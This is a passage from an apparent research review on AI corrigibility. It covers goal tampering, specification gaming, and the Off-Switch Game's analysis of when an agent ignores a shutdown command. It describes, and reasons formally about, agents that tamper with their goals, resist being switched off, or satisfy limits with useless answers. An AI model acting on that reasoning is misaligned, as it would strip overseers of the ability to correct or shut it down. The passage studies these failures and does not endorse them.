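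*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal test for the first problem, which it calls goal tampering. The test looks at the value the agent's goal assigns to a situation in which the goal has changed, and caps it at the value the same situation would have had with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper. For example, if fetching the red ball is worth 0.6 and typing "blue" is worth 1, the cap reduces the 1 to 0.6, and typing is no longer the better action.

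Experimenters could send the same goal through an authorized and an unauthorized channel, change which label each channel carries, and let the agent write to one of them. Guo and colleagues did part of this experiment by testing how a language model handles conflicts between labelled sources. They did not test for tampering, because their model could not rewrite its own system message.

Even the right person can write a bad goal. Soares and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that had to design an oscillator. One of its designs instead used the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A language model makes the same kind of mistake when it satisfies a numerical limit with a useless answer. Someone who wants an agent to pursue exactly what they ask for may accept such mistakes in exchange for obedience, but most people would rather the agent noticed the problem.

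*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proposes an agent that accounts for possible error in its estimate of utility and treats a person's decision to switch it off as information about what is good. If the agent assigns its plan an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −1, and switching off is worth 0, then going ahead is worth 0.6 on average. Letting a person decide is worth 0.8 if that person always judges correctly, so the agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

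If the person judges wrongly with probability $q$, letting them decide is worth only

$$
0.8(1-q) - 0.2q = 0.8 - q,
$$

and the agent does better to ignore them once $q$ exceeds 0.2. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the same weakness, noting that such an agent may disregard a shutdown command from somebody who is likely to choose badly. Soares and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose programmers build an agent that is uncertain what satisfies people but certain that it should maximize their inner satisfaction. It would happily learn which drugs people prefer, and would still resist being switched off when they objected to the drugging.

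An agent that treats its supplied goal as evidence of what people want can be more helpful than an obedient one when the goal contains a mistake, but it doesn't defer in the sense of pursuing whatever objective people supply. Experimenters could tell the two apart by giving an agent a goal with an obvious mistake and a chance to ask about it, then sending a correction. They would vary how often the person sending it had been wrong before. An obedient agent should accept every correction, while one that treats goals as evidence should accept fewer from an unreliable person. Yoon and colleagues used prompts that resemble the first part of this test, and models satisfied some of them with useless answers, but the researchers did not send corrections.
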